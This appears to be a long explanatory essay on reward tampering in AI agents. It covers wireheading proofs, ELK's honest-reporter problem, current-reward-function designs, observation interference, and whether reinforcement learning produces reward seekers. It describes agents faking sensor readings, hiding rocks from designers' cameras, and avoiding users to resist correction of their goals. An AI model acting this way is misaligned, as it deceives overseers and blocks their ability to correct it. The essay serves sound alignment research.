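An agent that correctly explains the false reward might know the paper is fake and still want the 1, so its objective has to change as well. Everitt and Hutter try to change it with *value reinforcement learning*, in which the agent uses rewards to infer an unknown utility function and then tries to satisfy that function.

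In their model, a principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the true state *s* and gives it an *inner reward* *u*(*s*). The agent sees only the observed reward *r*. It has two sets of beliefs. *B* predicts what state each action leads to and what reward the agent will observe there. *C* gives the probability of each candidate utility function, and so also what an honest sensor would probably report. The value of an action *a* is

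*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *B*(*r* | *s*) · *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) · *u*(*s*), summed over all *s*, *r* and *u*

The agent imagines the state it will reach and the reward it will see, updates its beliefs about the utility function, and then scores the state with the updated beliefs.

This does nothing to prevent tampering. Everitt and Hutter show that the agent assigns every action the same value as a plain reward maximiser would. After seeing a reward of *r* in some state, the agent concludes that the state is worth *r*, so it values a fake reward as much as a real one.

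Their example is a chess agent with two candidate utility functions. One has probability 2/3 and gives −1 for losing, and the other has probability 1/3 and gives +1. The agent can lose or reach a neutral position, which is worth 0 under both functions, and it can also fix its sensor at 1. Its best plan is to lose with the sensor fixed at 1, because seeing a 1 in a lost position will make it certain that its designers wanted it to lose. It scores the plan in advance as if they did. The agent tries to satisfy the true utility function, but it manufactures evidence for one that is easier to satisfy.

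To stop this, Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take an action only if *B* and *C* give the same probability to every reward in every state the action could lead to. With the sensor fixed at 1, *B* assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1 in the lost position, whereas *C* assigns it 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. In their analogy, deciding to look for milk in a fridge shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, although seeing the milk should. Tampering is like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

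For an agent that follows this rule, they prove that the value simplifies to

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *C*(*u*) · *u*(*s*)

The expected value no longer depends on the observed reward. Losing honestly is now worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position, so the agent has no incentive to lose or to falsify its sensor. It could still end up with a false sensor by accident. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the check in the neutral position, because both candidates predict 0 there.

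Everitt and Hutter also ran a small experiment with five world states, ten candidate utility functions and four sensor conditions: intact, sign reversed, stuck at the minimum of −3, and stuck at the maximum of 3. The plain reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the rule limited the other agent to choices with intact sensors. But they built the agents' predictions from a correct description of how each sensor condition affects the reward, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could learn those effects for itself.

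The proof is also limited to a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires *B* and *C* to agree whenever the sensor is intact. Everitt and Hutter suggest achieving this agreement by fitting *C* to a few states that designers know to be untampered, which is much easier than listing every way to tamper. However, they acknowledge that some utility functions directly assign high utility to self-delusion. "The sensor reads 1" could be a candidate, and it would match the intended function in every untampered state. This is the camera hypothesis again, and the designers would have to exclude it or give it a low prior.

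### Learning the intended reward directly

Everitt and Hutter also discuss a more direct approach, in which the agent chooses the action with the highest expected inner reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence of it. They think this would probably solve the problem, since a fake reading adds nothing to the inner reward. But the agent would need a model of how its evidence becomes corrupted, with a correct probability for each observed reward given the state of the world and the inner reward. They fear that this is too hard to specify in most contexts.

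The designers of the diamond robot would have to tell it that the count means nothing when there is tape on the lens. If the robot represents the world with a neural network, they may not be able to find the part that represents tape. They would also have to think of reflections, photographs, faults in the cable and anything else that could distort the count. If they leave out photographs, a robot that happens to roll past one will trust the high count and conclude that its designers value standing in front of photographs. A more intelligent robot would understand photographs better, but it couldn't learn from its rewards that the designers don't want photographs to count.

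Everitt and colleagues note that many proposals for learning the right reward function use feedback on hypothetical situations, which they call *decoupled feedback*. If people can tell the robot what they think of a taped lens while its own lens is clean, the tape can't distort their answer. This makes it much easier for designers to provide evidence against tampering. But Cohen's argument still seems to apply to the channel that carries the answers, because an agent could conclude that the answers themselves are what matters.

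### A vault with a camera

The same ambiguity appears in a system that only answers questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the *predictor*, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. Humans judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose predicted videos they like. Some action sequences are too complicated for humans to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

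If the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, its internal calculations must include information about the robber. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second part that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for humans to label with confidence. With an honest reporter, people could reject plans that involve tampering without having to understand how the tampering works.

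Two quite different reporters would have the same training loss if humans labelled every case correctly. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ when the AI finds a trick that people can't detect. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there. If the people who label the data ever make a mistake, the training favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

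Better training data can rule out some reporters that simulate a human observer, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues consider having a human operator sabotage the vault and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one. An observer who checks only three others will miss it, and so will a reporter that imitates that observer. A reporter that imitates someone who checks all hundred will get the label right, but it is still simulating a human instead of reporting the vault's actual state. It will fail later, when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants can help the operator label more cases correctly, but a reporter that simulates the assisted human can match those labels too.

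Christiano and colleagues conclude that the training needs some regulariser or inductive bias that favours the translator. A regulariser is an extra term in the training score that rewards or penalises a property of the model other than its accuracy. They look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. They don't claim that ordinary training would produce the simulator. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, since translating what the predictor already knows may be the most natural way to answer. Cohen relies on a similar judgement about simplicity when he exempts the chess program.

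It has been difficult to find a regulariser that reliably favours the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, while the translator's answer also depends on what happened in the vault. But a dishonest reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random.

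## Capable agents that would not tamper for reward

Even if no one can teach an agent a world-based goal, an agent that had one would be a good test of the claim that every capable agent tampers. The best-known short version of that claim is a joke, the "Lebowski theorem", which the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed in a tweet and named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. It holds that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Handelman (2018) reposted the tweet in April 2018 in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*.

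*The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, calls the tweet tongue-in-cheek and reads it as an answer to Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories. On this reading, the AI would see how much work that is and alter itself to stop caring about paperclips. The post finds the same idea in Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, where a clever enough machine first considers whether doing a job is easier than getting out of it.

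There is no general proof that a sufficiently intelligent rational agent must tamper with the sensor that measures its success, but a similar result can be proved for an agent that values reward. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), such an agent can take an action that fixes every later reward at a constant, and under the paper's assumptions this beats every course of action without tampering. Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser, which has a delusion box, is in a similar position.

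A maximiser has no general dislike of work, and effort counts against a plan only if it uses up something the agent values. Bach's wording, however, makes difficulty the reason for hacking, and a commenter under the LessWrong essay *The Lebowski Theorem* asks whether the argument assumes a lazy AI. The difficulty of the task matters less than whether the hack would get the agent anything it wants.

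The essay quotes the usual reply, from Stephen Omohundro (2008). He imagines a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it will win, with a counter in memory to track wins. If its internal model represents chess and winning correctly, the machine will predict that a version of itself that simply increases the counter would win fewer games, so that plan scores badly. In Yudkowsky's version, Gandhi currently doesn't want people killed, so he refuses a pill that would make him want to kill them.

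The essay also argues on Bach's behalf that a machine rewarded according to the counter would have no reason to care about "real" wins. That is true if the machine plans for a high counter, but then it has a reading-based goal and is a different machine from Omohundro's. A second objection on Bach's behalf is that Omohundro makes alignment look suspiciously easy, since a machine that understands winning so well should also understand an instruction to avoid catastrophes. This objection seems to fail, because Omohundro's machine needs only *some* goal about the world, which need not be the one its designers intended. Another commenter imagines an AI that acquires a goal only loosely related to its reward and fills the universe with chessboards piled high with tiny pieces. That AI would have no use for a false counter, even though it would be a disaster.

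### Scoring the future with the present goal

Everitt and colleagues trace the formal version of this reply to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem. His Gödel machine can rewrite even its own reward program, so he designed it to score simulated futures with its current reward program. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation*.

Let *S*ₜ be the state of the world at step *t* and Θₜ the settings of the reward program at that step. The observed reward is then *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ). A standard agent that is planning at step *k* maximises

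Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ), summed over all later steps *t*

while an agent with Schmidhuber's design maximises

Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ), summed over the same steps.

The two differ only in the subscript on Θ. The standard agent can raise its total by improving the states or by changing the later settings. The other agent can only improve the states. A different Θₖ might give it a higher total, but Θₖ is already set when it acts.

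*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves what follows from this for agents that can replace their own policy or utility function with almost any other at any step. In its example, a chess agent that plays through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move. The command makes the agent's utility function return 1 whatever happens.

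A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment, so it submits the command. If it discounts each further step by a factor γ, the command is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most any plan can be worth. A *realistic* agent scores the same future with its present utility function. It predicts that after the command its future self would value every position equally and have no reason to play well, so it does not exploit the bug.

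The proof for the realistic agent is by contradiction. Suppose the agent switches to a new policy that, judged by the original utility function, does worse than the old one after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so switching has a lower expected value than keeping the old policy. But the agent picks the action with the highest expected value, so it wouldn't have switched. Every policy it adopts must therefore be as good as the original, judged by the original utility function.

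The realistic agent is a coherent counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent rational agent would necessarily tamper with its reward program. It plans perfectly and knows exactly how to rewrite its own goal, but it doesn't, because it predicts that a successor satisfied with the new goal would play badly. Better predictions would only make this clearer to the agent.

### What the agent expects to happen to its goal

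In the grid with adjustable reward settings, the design can still lead to two different outcomes. The grid's program initially gives a reward of +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The grid has switches for these settings and a user who resets both settings to their intended values if the robot walks to the user's square.

Suppose the robot can bring two rocks and one diamond to the goal area, and consider only the final reward. A robot with Schmidhuber's design can either foresee how changing its program would alter its later behaviour or ignore this, which gives three ways to score a plan.

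| Plan | Scored by the program in force at the end | Scored by the present program, changes foreseen | Scored by the present program, changes ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch diamonds to +1, then collect everything | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Avoid the user and collect rocks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pass the user, then follow the corrected program | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The standard robot uses the first column of scores, which favours tampering.

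The robot that foresees changes leaves the switches alone, but it also avoids the user, because it protects its goal from everyone, and gathers rocks, because that goal is wrong. Omohundro predicted this drive to preserve goals. Everitt and colleagues warned in 2016 that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct its utility function. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it will want to stop learning. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, since exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

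The robot that ignores changes picks each action as if its present program would never change. All three plans then seem to end with two rocks, so it has no reason to seek out the switches or avoid the user. It goes past the user, who corrects its program, and it gathers the diamond as its designers intended.

The 2016 paper proves that a closely related agent, which it calls *ignorant*, assigns a plan the same value whatever the plan does to the agent's future policy. Because of this indifference, the agent could wreck its own circuitry by accident. The robot on the grid would likewise walk over a switch that lay on its shortest route. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues treated this as a choice for the designers, who must decide whether it matters more to protect the program from accidents or to be able to change it. They added that the learning algorithm may make this choice by default. Some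 variants of SARSA, which learns from the action it actually takes next, may foresee changes, while Q-learning, which learns from the best available next action, may ignore them.

Either robot might change its program in some environments. The argument holds only if the program is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the robot's actions. If other people or machines can read the program, the robot might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate, and its *present* goal could favour this. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a test that would catch such cases. The test uses the present goal to value each situation in which the goal has changed, and caps that value at the value of the same situation with the goal intact. If the cap changes which actions are best, the goal gives the agent an incentive to tamper with it.

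If a robot foresees changes, the settings must also carry no information about the world. Otherwise it might alter them just to learn something from the user's reaction. In these cases the agent tampers because doing so helps it get what it already wants, not because of the inflated score that Bach's argument relies on.

### Two sets of experiments

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, report a test on another version of the grid. As in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, words on the grid state some of the rules, and the player can push them around. The program at first rewards diamonds, but there are more rocks than diamonds, so an agent earns the most by pushing the reward word so that it applies to rocks and then collecting them.

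A standard agent soon learned that it could get more reward by tampering. The agent with Schmidhuber's design didn't tamper, so it collected less reward, but it did much better than the standard agent at the task of gathering diamonds.

The researchers trained this agent to estimate separately the future number of rocks and the future number of diamonds in the goal area. The current setting determines which number the agent maximises, so if it pushes the word by accident, it starts to pursue rocks. This shows that the design works in a learning agent when designers tell it how to read its reward settings. It doesn't show whether an agent would arrive at such a design without that help.

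*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapted the idea to common algorithms that learn from stored experience. When the agent receives a reward that differs enough from its prediction, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies using the agent's current estimate of what is valuable, and stores the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If the estimate is always within ε of true performance, the method rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε.

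The researchers' version of rocks and diamonds has a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The agents first trained on a grid without the switch. Over ten runs on the full grid, an ordinary agent exploited the switch, while an agent using the new method gathered diamonds about as well as one trained on the true reward. Results were similar in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks.

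The early training without the switch seems to account for much of this. Without it, the method did no better than the ordinary agent on a box-moving task. As few as 300 steps of it prevented hacking in every run, even though most of the agents had not yet learned the best policy. The researchers also tried freezing the reward estimate after the early training and dropping the comparison of copies. This matched the agent trained on true reward in five of the seven tasks, but performance collapsed where the frozen estimate contained errors. An agent that judges changes by its present goal needs to acquire a reasonable goal before it meets the exploit. Opryshko and colleagues accept that their method wouldn't stop an agent from circling for points in the boat race, because the agent would already have learned to value the points.

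### False inputs to an unchanged program

Everything so far concerns changes to the reward program, but the robot with tape on its lens leaves that program unchanged. The current program counts the diamonds in the picture, so it already scores four fakes as four diamonds, and a robot with Schmidhuber's design would therefore tape its lens.

The 2016 paper acknowledges this in a footnote. The realistic chess agent keeps its utility function, but the proof does not rule out that it alters the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. The utility function in that example returns the latest reward, so the goal the agent preserves is defined by the reading.

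Opryshko and colleagues found the same limit in the tomato-watering task, where stepping into a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. Their method prevented hacking there only when they gave the agent a model of the environment that tracked the real tomatoes. When the model instead treated every square that looked like a watered tomato as one, the agent could not use its present goal to distinguish watering from stepping into the bucket.

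One remedy is to give the reward program the full history of actions and observations instead of only the latest picture. The program could then detect that the robot had stepped onto the tape square and withhold the reward. Everitt and colleagues credit Daniel Dewey (2011) with a version of this, which he called observation-utility maximisation. If some fixed policy reliably does the job, a reward program can prevent sensor tampering by giving reward only as long as the history matches that policy. On the diamond grid, it would reward a robot that goes one step up, then steps to the right, and then stops. But anyone who could specify that policy would find it easier to program the robot directly, so a useful reward program would have to recognise finished work and leave the robot to find its own route.

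### Reward for what the agent believes

Hibbard's 2012 proposal, which he restates in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, bases utility on the agent's model of the world. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the program receives the agent's *belief state* *B*ₜ, a summary of what the agent has learned that it uses to predict what it will see. When Hibbard's proposal and Schmidhuber's are put together, the agent at step *k* maximises

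Σ *R*(*B*ₜ; Θₖ), summed over all later steps *t*.

When the diamond robot considers the tape, it predicts that the picture will show four diamonds and that the real diamond will stay where it is. Only the second prediction affects the reward, so the robot gains nothing from the tape. It still uses pictures as evidence about where the diamond is, which gives it a reason to keep its lens clean.

Hibbard compares this to his reasons for not taking methamphetamine. From his model of the world, he predicts that the drug would make him stop valuing his health and his wife. He values them now, so he counts that as a bad outcome.

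The proposal works only if the belief state tracks the real diamond separately from its picture. Training a robot to predict what its camera will show encourages this to some extent on the grid, where an attempt to add a fifth fake clears the lens. To predict what it will see after that, the robot has to remember where the diamond is. More generally, according to Everitt and colleagues, training on prediction encourages a model to represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation could reveal that progress. If the tape could never come off and the robot had no other way to check, this training would therefore not encourage it to keep track of the diamond once the tape was on.

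The way the agent encodes its beliefs must also stay fixed, unless the reward program changes with it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches from the first model to the second, a reward program written for the first will encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing outside the agent has changed. Either further training or the agent itself could cause such a switch.

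An agent that foresees a change to its predictive model may try to prevent it, while an agent that ignores the change has no incentive to interfere. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an agent that combines belief-based reward with this change-ignoring design has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward.

### Where the design could fail

A reward program can misread accurate beliefs. Suppose it was written to respond to the part of the robot's belief state that is active when there is a diamond in the goal area, but that part is also active for photographs of diamonds. The robot can tell a photograph from a diamond, but the program rewards both, so the robot may still put up a photograph. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes the same difficulty for the designers of the vault.

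Hibbard acknowledges that his proposal requires an accurate model of the environment, but says an agent with an inaccurate one would have simpler and more serious problems. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair answer about the agent's own errors, since an agent would have to correct most of them to be capable. It doesn't address misreading, in which the model is accurate but the program that interprets it is wrong. The agent could become more competent without any pressure to correct that program.

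Stuart Armstrong raises a different worry in *Superintelligence and wireheading*, which is that one part of an AI could wirehead even if the AI as a whole has a goal about the world. He divides an AI into modules that interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict outcomes, assign values and make the final decision. Usually the decision module just picks the plan that the value module rates highest. But if the decision module became superintelligent and excelled at obtaining high ratings, it might choose actions that lead the value module to give inflated ratings later, or rewire the value module and then guard it.

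A commenter on the essay asks why anyone would train the decision module to improve the ratings of *future* decisions, when its job is to make the current decision well. Even if the module searched hard for a good action, it wouldn't obviously have a reason to influence later ratings. The commenter also questions why the planning or prediction modules would seek more resources, since the value module would evaluate any plan to get them.

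According to these replies, the danger depends on how the agent's parts were made, and great intelligence alone doesn't produce it. A decision module trained on the ratings it accumulated over a long period would have the motive Armstrong describes, but one scored on each choice separately probably wouldn't. So the objection identifies a way the design could fail, and it is a reason not to assume that everything inside an agent shares the agent's goal.

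In practice, perhaps nobody knows how to give a powerful learning system this kind of goal. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter believe that most model-based algorithms, which plan with an explicit model of the world, would be relatively easy to convert, and that algorithms without such a model may be harder. But the conversion requires a reward program that the agent can query about imagined situations, and to prevent sensor tampering as well, the program must be able to read the agent's beliefs. Opryshko and colleagues relied on early data that contained no hacking, and in the tomato task they also relied on a world model that they supplied themselves.

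This difficulty doesn't show that tampering is inevitable, but it affects what trained systems are likely to do, because the agents people can build may be ones that would tamper.

### Tampering to mislead other people

All of these designs remove one motive for tampering, the agent's desire for a high score. An agent that cares only about the world can still have a reason to tamper, because people also read the sensor and act on what it shows.

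The robot that wants rocks in the goal area and foresees changes to its program can have a reason to falsify the sensor that measures its success, even though its goal is entirely about the world. Suppose the designers watch the goal area through their own camera and will send the user to correct the robot if they see rocks there. Putting a picture of a diamond on the camera's lens would not itself add to the robot's score, but it would hide the rocks. In the table above, the robot gets 2 if it can gather rocks undisturbed and −1 if the user corrects it, so hiding the rocks is worth up to 3 to the robot, minus any score it loses by putting up the picture.

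A robot that ignores changes to its program would have no reason to resist the correction, but it could still have a reason to stop the designers from carrying the rocks away, since that changes the world directly. Making an agent indifferent to one kind of intervention does not make it indifferent to everything else people might do after looking at a camera.

The robot in this example has the wrong goal, but having the right one doesn't always solve the problem, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They study a human and an AI assistant who want exactly the same thing, although only the human knows at first what that is, and each may see only part of the world. An action by the assistant counts as *interference* if another action would have had the same effects on the world and on the immediate reward, but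 would have given the human a more informative observation. The paper gives three reasons why a well-meaning assistant might interfere.

The assistant may know something that it can't tell the human directly. Suppose it can't speak but can cover either of two gauges, and it has learned that the machine behind the left one is about to fail. Covering the left gauge hides its reading, but it also warns a human who understands the signal about the failure, which matters more than the reading. Emmons and colleagues prove that the best possible combination of the human's and the assistant's policies sometimes requires such actions, even when the human plays optimally. They also prove that at least one optimal combination involves no interference if the assistant's policy is judged as a whole instead of action by action.

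The assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. If she simply makes the choice with the best immediate result, hiding some information from her can make that choice reveal her preferences. The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if she can tell it her preferences, or if she plays optimally.

The third reason applies when the human makes mistakes. If she makes more of them when she has complete information, the assistant may do better by leaving some of it out to make her decision easier. Out of context, this could be hard to tell apart from manipulation.

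Interference always destroys some information, and an experimental model compared this loss with the benefit of communicating. The assistant's incentive to interfere grew with the amount of private information it had. These results come from particular games. They show that a shared goal doesn't guarantee an untampered sensor reading, but not that helpful assistants will often cover up sensors.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs. The assistant has made her less certain but has not misled her. The rock-gathering robot's picture of a diamond, however, works only as long as its designers don't know why it is there.

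## Whether reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward

Unlike the diamond robots so far, a system that learns by reinforcement doesn't have a goal that somebody wrote down for it. Engineers choose a reward and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm keeps changing the system so that it earns more reward. Whether it follows that the finished system wants reward, and would take it from a taped lens as readily as from a real diamond, depends on what reward does during training.

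### What a reward does to a policy

Engineers train many systems, including language models, with *policy-gradient* methods. The policy is a neural network that takes in the agent's situation and gives each available action a probability. The agent samples actions from those probabilities, and the reward program scores the result. The algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions with high scores become more probable in similar situations. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, the adjustment is

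θ ← θ + α · *r* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, α for the step size and *r* for the reward. The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make the sampled action *a* more probable in situation *s*, and the reward only sets how far to move them. Practical versions usually subtract an average reward from *r*, so a below-average result makes the action less probable.

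The reward appears only as a multiplier in the update. The network does not have to receive it as an input, predict it or contain any concept of it. If engineers delete the reward program after training, the network behaves as before.

Suppose the diamond robot makes one choice per episode. It can push the diamond for a reward of 1, wander for a reward of 0, or tape its lens for a reward of 4. The policy stores one adjustable number per action, and each action's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its number. α is 0.5.

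| Action | Before | After one episode of pushing | After one episode of taping instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the diamond | 60% | 69% | 50% |
| Wander | 40% | 31% | 50% |
| Tape the lens | 1 in a million | 0.94 in a million | 20 in a million |

After an episode of pushing, taping becomes slightly less probable, even though it gives four times the reward. The update doesn't depend on the reward that taping would have given. If the robot tapes its lens, a single update makes taping about twenty times more probable, but the probability is still only roughly one in 50,000.

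The average update over every action the robot might sample favours taping the lens, because 4 is well above the average reward of 0.6. An algorithm that computed this average exactly would produce a robot that tapes its lens. A real algorithm estimates the average from samples, and only the one episode in a million where the robot tries taping makes taping more likely.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues from this mechanism that reinforcement learning will not generally produce a *reward optimizer*, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

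In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button when it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is mostly processing trash and cans at that moment, so each press strengthens whatever computations led it to put the trash in the can. If the robot later learns that the button has this effect, it can work out that pressing the button would make it more likely to press it again. But its training has strengthened decisions about trash, and those give it no reason to want that outcome.

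Training selects for high reward, but that alone doesn't mean it produces agents that seek reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects, equally strongly, for everything that always accompanies it. If a game gives reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red things. By the same reasoning, training doesn't select against agents that seek reward as long as reward and task coincide.

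Turner expects an agent to acquire other values before it comes to want reward. A robot that already wants the trash put away would not press the reward button, for the same reason that the realistic agent declined to rewrite its utility function. The robot must acquire that goal before it discovers the button, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can model what pressing it would do. Opryshko and colleagues' results with early training that contained no exploit give this advice some small-scale support.

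Even a robot with no interest in reward might take control of the reward button from its designers. Turner quotes his collaborator Quintin Pope as saying that the AI would probably want control of the button to prevent updates it wouldn't endorse.

Turner accepts that AIXI would maximise reward, since it is defined to do so, but he doesn't believe that real training approaches AIXI as it scales up. His thesis is about what primarily motivates capable agents, and he expects them to have some weaker desire for reward as well.

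### Whether training ever samples the exploit

Some mathematical results guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, which seems to contradict Turner. *Value iteration*, for example, keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. After enough passes, a very large reward affects the agent's choices in every state from which it can be reached. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would have to cross the world to take cocaine. Guarantees for agents that learn by trial require them to try everything often enough, and an AI in the physical world that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself.

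How often an agent stumbles on tampering therefore matters a lot. If it tampers with probability *p* in each episode, independently of the others, the probability that it tampers at least once in *N* episodes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Chance of tampering per episode | At least one case in 100,000 episodes | Average number of cases | Episodes needed for an even chance of one |
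|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 693,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 1 | 69,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 | 6,930 |
| 1 in 1,000 | almost certain | 100 | 693 |

In a training run of about 100,000 episodes, an agent that starts with a one-in-a-million chance per episode of tampering with the sensor will probably never do it, while an agent that starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance will do it about a hundred times, and each time will make the next more likely.

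An agent's knowledge can move it from one end of this table to the other. Suppose an exploit requires ten correct steps in a row. An agent that picks the right step a quarter of the time completes all ten about once in a million attempts. An agent that understands the machinery well enough to get each step right nine times out of ten, once it has started, succeeds in 35% of attempts. So capability can make an agent more likely to be reinforced for tampering, even if it had no prior wish for reward. The agent in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument doesn't depend on luck, because it tests its sensor deliberately.

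Training can't directly reinforce behaviour that the agent never tries, but such behaviour may still arise by generalisation, because an update for one situation changes parameters that the network uses in many others. A model that has earned reward by editing a test file may edit a scoring script the first time it sees one. Turner gives the similar example of a person who already runs from wolves and easily learns to run from bears. How far such habits spread is an empirical question. Turner cites Anthropic's experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which tampering was rare, as evidence for his view.

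### Planners, and learners that become planners

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without an explicit model of the world. A model-based agent can search for the plan with the highest predicted reward, as Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser does. A simpler example is a program that has a language model write sixteen answers and returns the one that a learned reward program scores highest. The whole system searches for a high score, whatever the language model inside it was trained to do.

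An agent that searches for reward won't always consider tampering. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, plans by imagining sequences of moves. Its model of the world contains only a board and the rules, so it can't consider interfering with its computer or the register that holds its score. Turner says he wouldn't expect reward optimisation from tree search that relies on a network's evaluations of positions. He guesses that the main factor is how much of an agent's computation is search at the moment of choice. A planner with a wide enough model of the world might choose to tamper, unless it scores its plans in one of the ways that Schmidhuber and Hibbard proposed.

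Restricting the thesis to model-free methods also protects it less than it seems to, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that does its own planning. A standard kind of example comes from meta-learning, the study of systems that learn how to learn. An agent chooses repeatedly between two levers, one of which gives reward. If its network has no memory and no inputs, policy-gradient training gives it a habit such as "pull the left lever". If the levers are swapped after training stops, it keeps pulling the left one. The result is different if the network has memory and receives its own past rewards as input, and the levers are swapped at random during training. After training stops, this network responds to a swap by trying the old lever a few times and then changing over. The training algorithm only strengthened successful behaviour, which in this case was keeping track of where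 the reward is.

In this unusual setup, the agent could see its rewards and the payoffs changed within its lifetime, so it could do well only by tracking reward. A language model usually receives no reward as input while it works. The example proves that policy-gradient training can produce a policy that tracks reward, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning of this kind inside a trained network. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle game much like the diamond grid, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They searched its internal activity for concepts that a planner would need, followed plans as they formed, and found that altering the plans directly changed the agent's behaviour. The ability to plan emerged in training together with an ability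 to benefit from extra computing time, and the agent's planning method resembled a search that works forward and backward at once.

So an agent trained by a model-free method may still be a planner, but the planning mechanism that Bush and colleagues found doesn't show that it plans *for reward*. In ordinary Sokoban, the same plan gets the boxes onto their squares and earns the reward for doing so. Both Turner's trash robot and a reward-seeker could contain such a mechanism.

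### Models that already know what reward is

Turner's 2022 essay considers why an agent early in training wouldn't think "if I put the trash away, I'll get reward" and have that thought reinforced. Turner answers that an agent working in a blue room could also think "if I put the trash away, the wall will be blue", and that neither thought seems more likely in a network that is only beginning to learn.

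Language models, by contrast, learn to predict enormous amounts of text before any reinforcement learning, and some of that text explains reward, graders and how an AI might cheat them. This is why Turner withdrew the argument in his December 2025 restatement. A model may already be reasoning about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and by his own account of how training works, reward can then strengthen that reasoning.

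He now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, and gives two further reasons. Pretrained models may pick up the stereotype that smart AIs always try to get reward, and act on it once they regard themselves as smart AIs. Giving a language model a chosen priority has also turned out to be easier than he expected, so someone who wanted a reward optimiser could probably make one, perhaps just by telling the model to be one.

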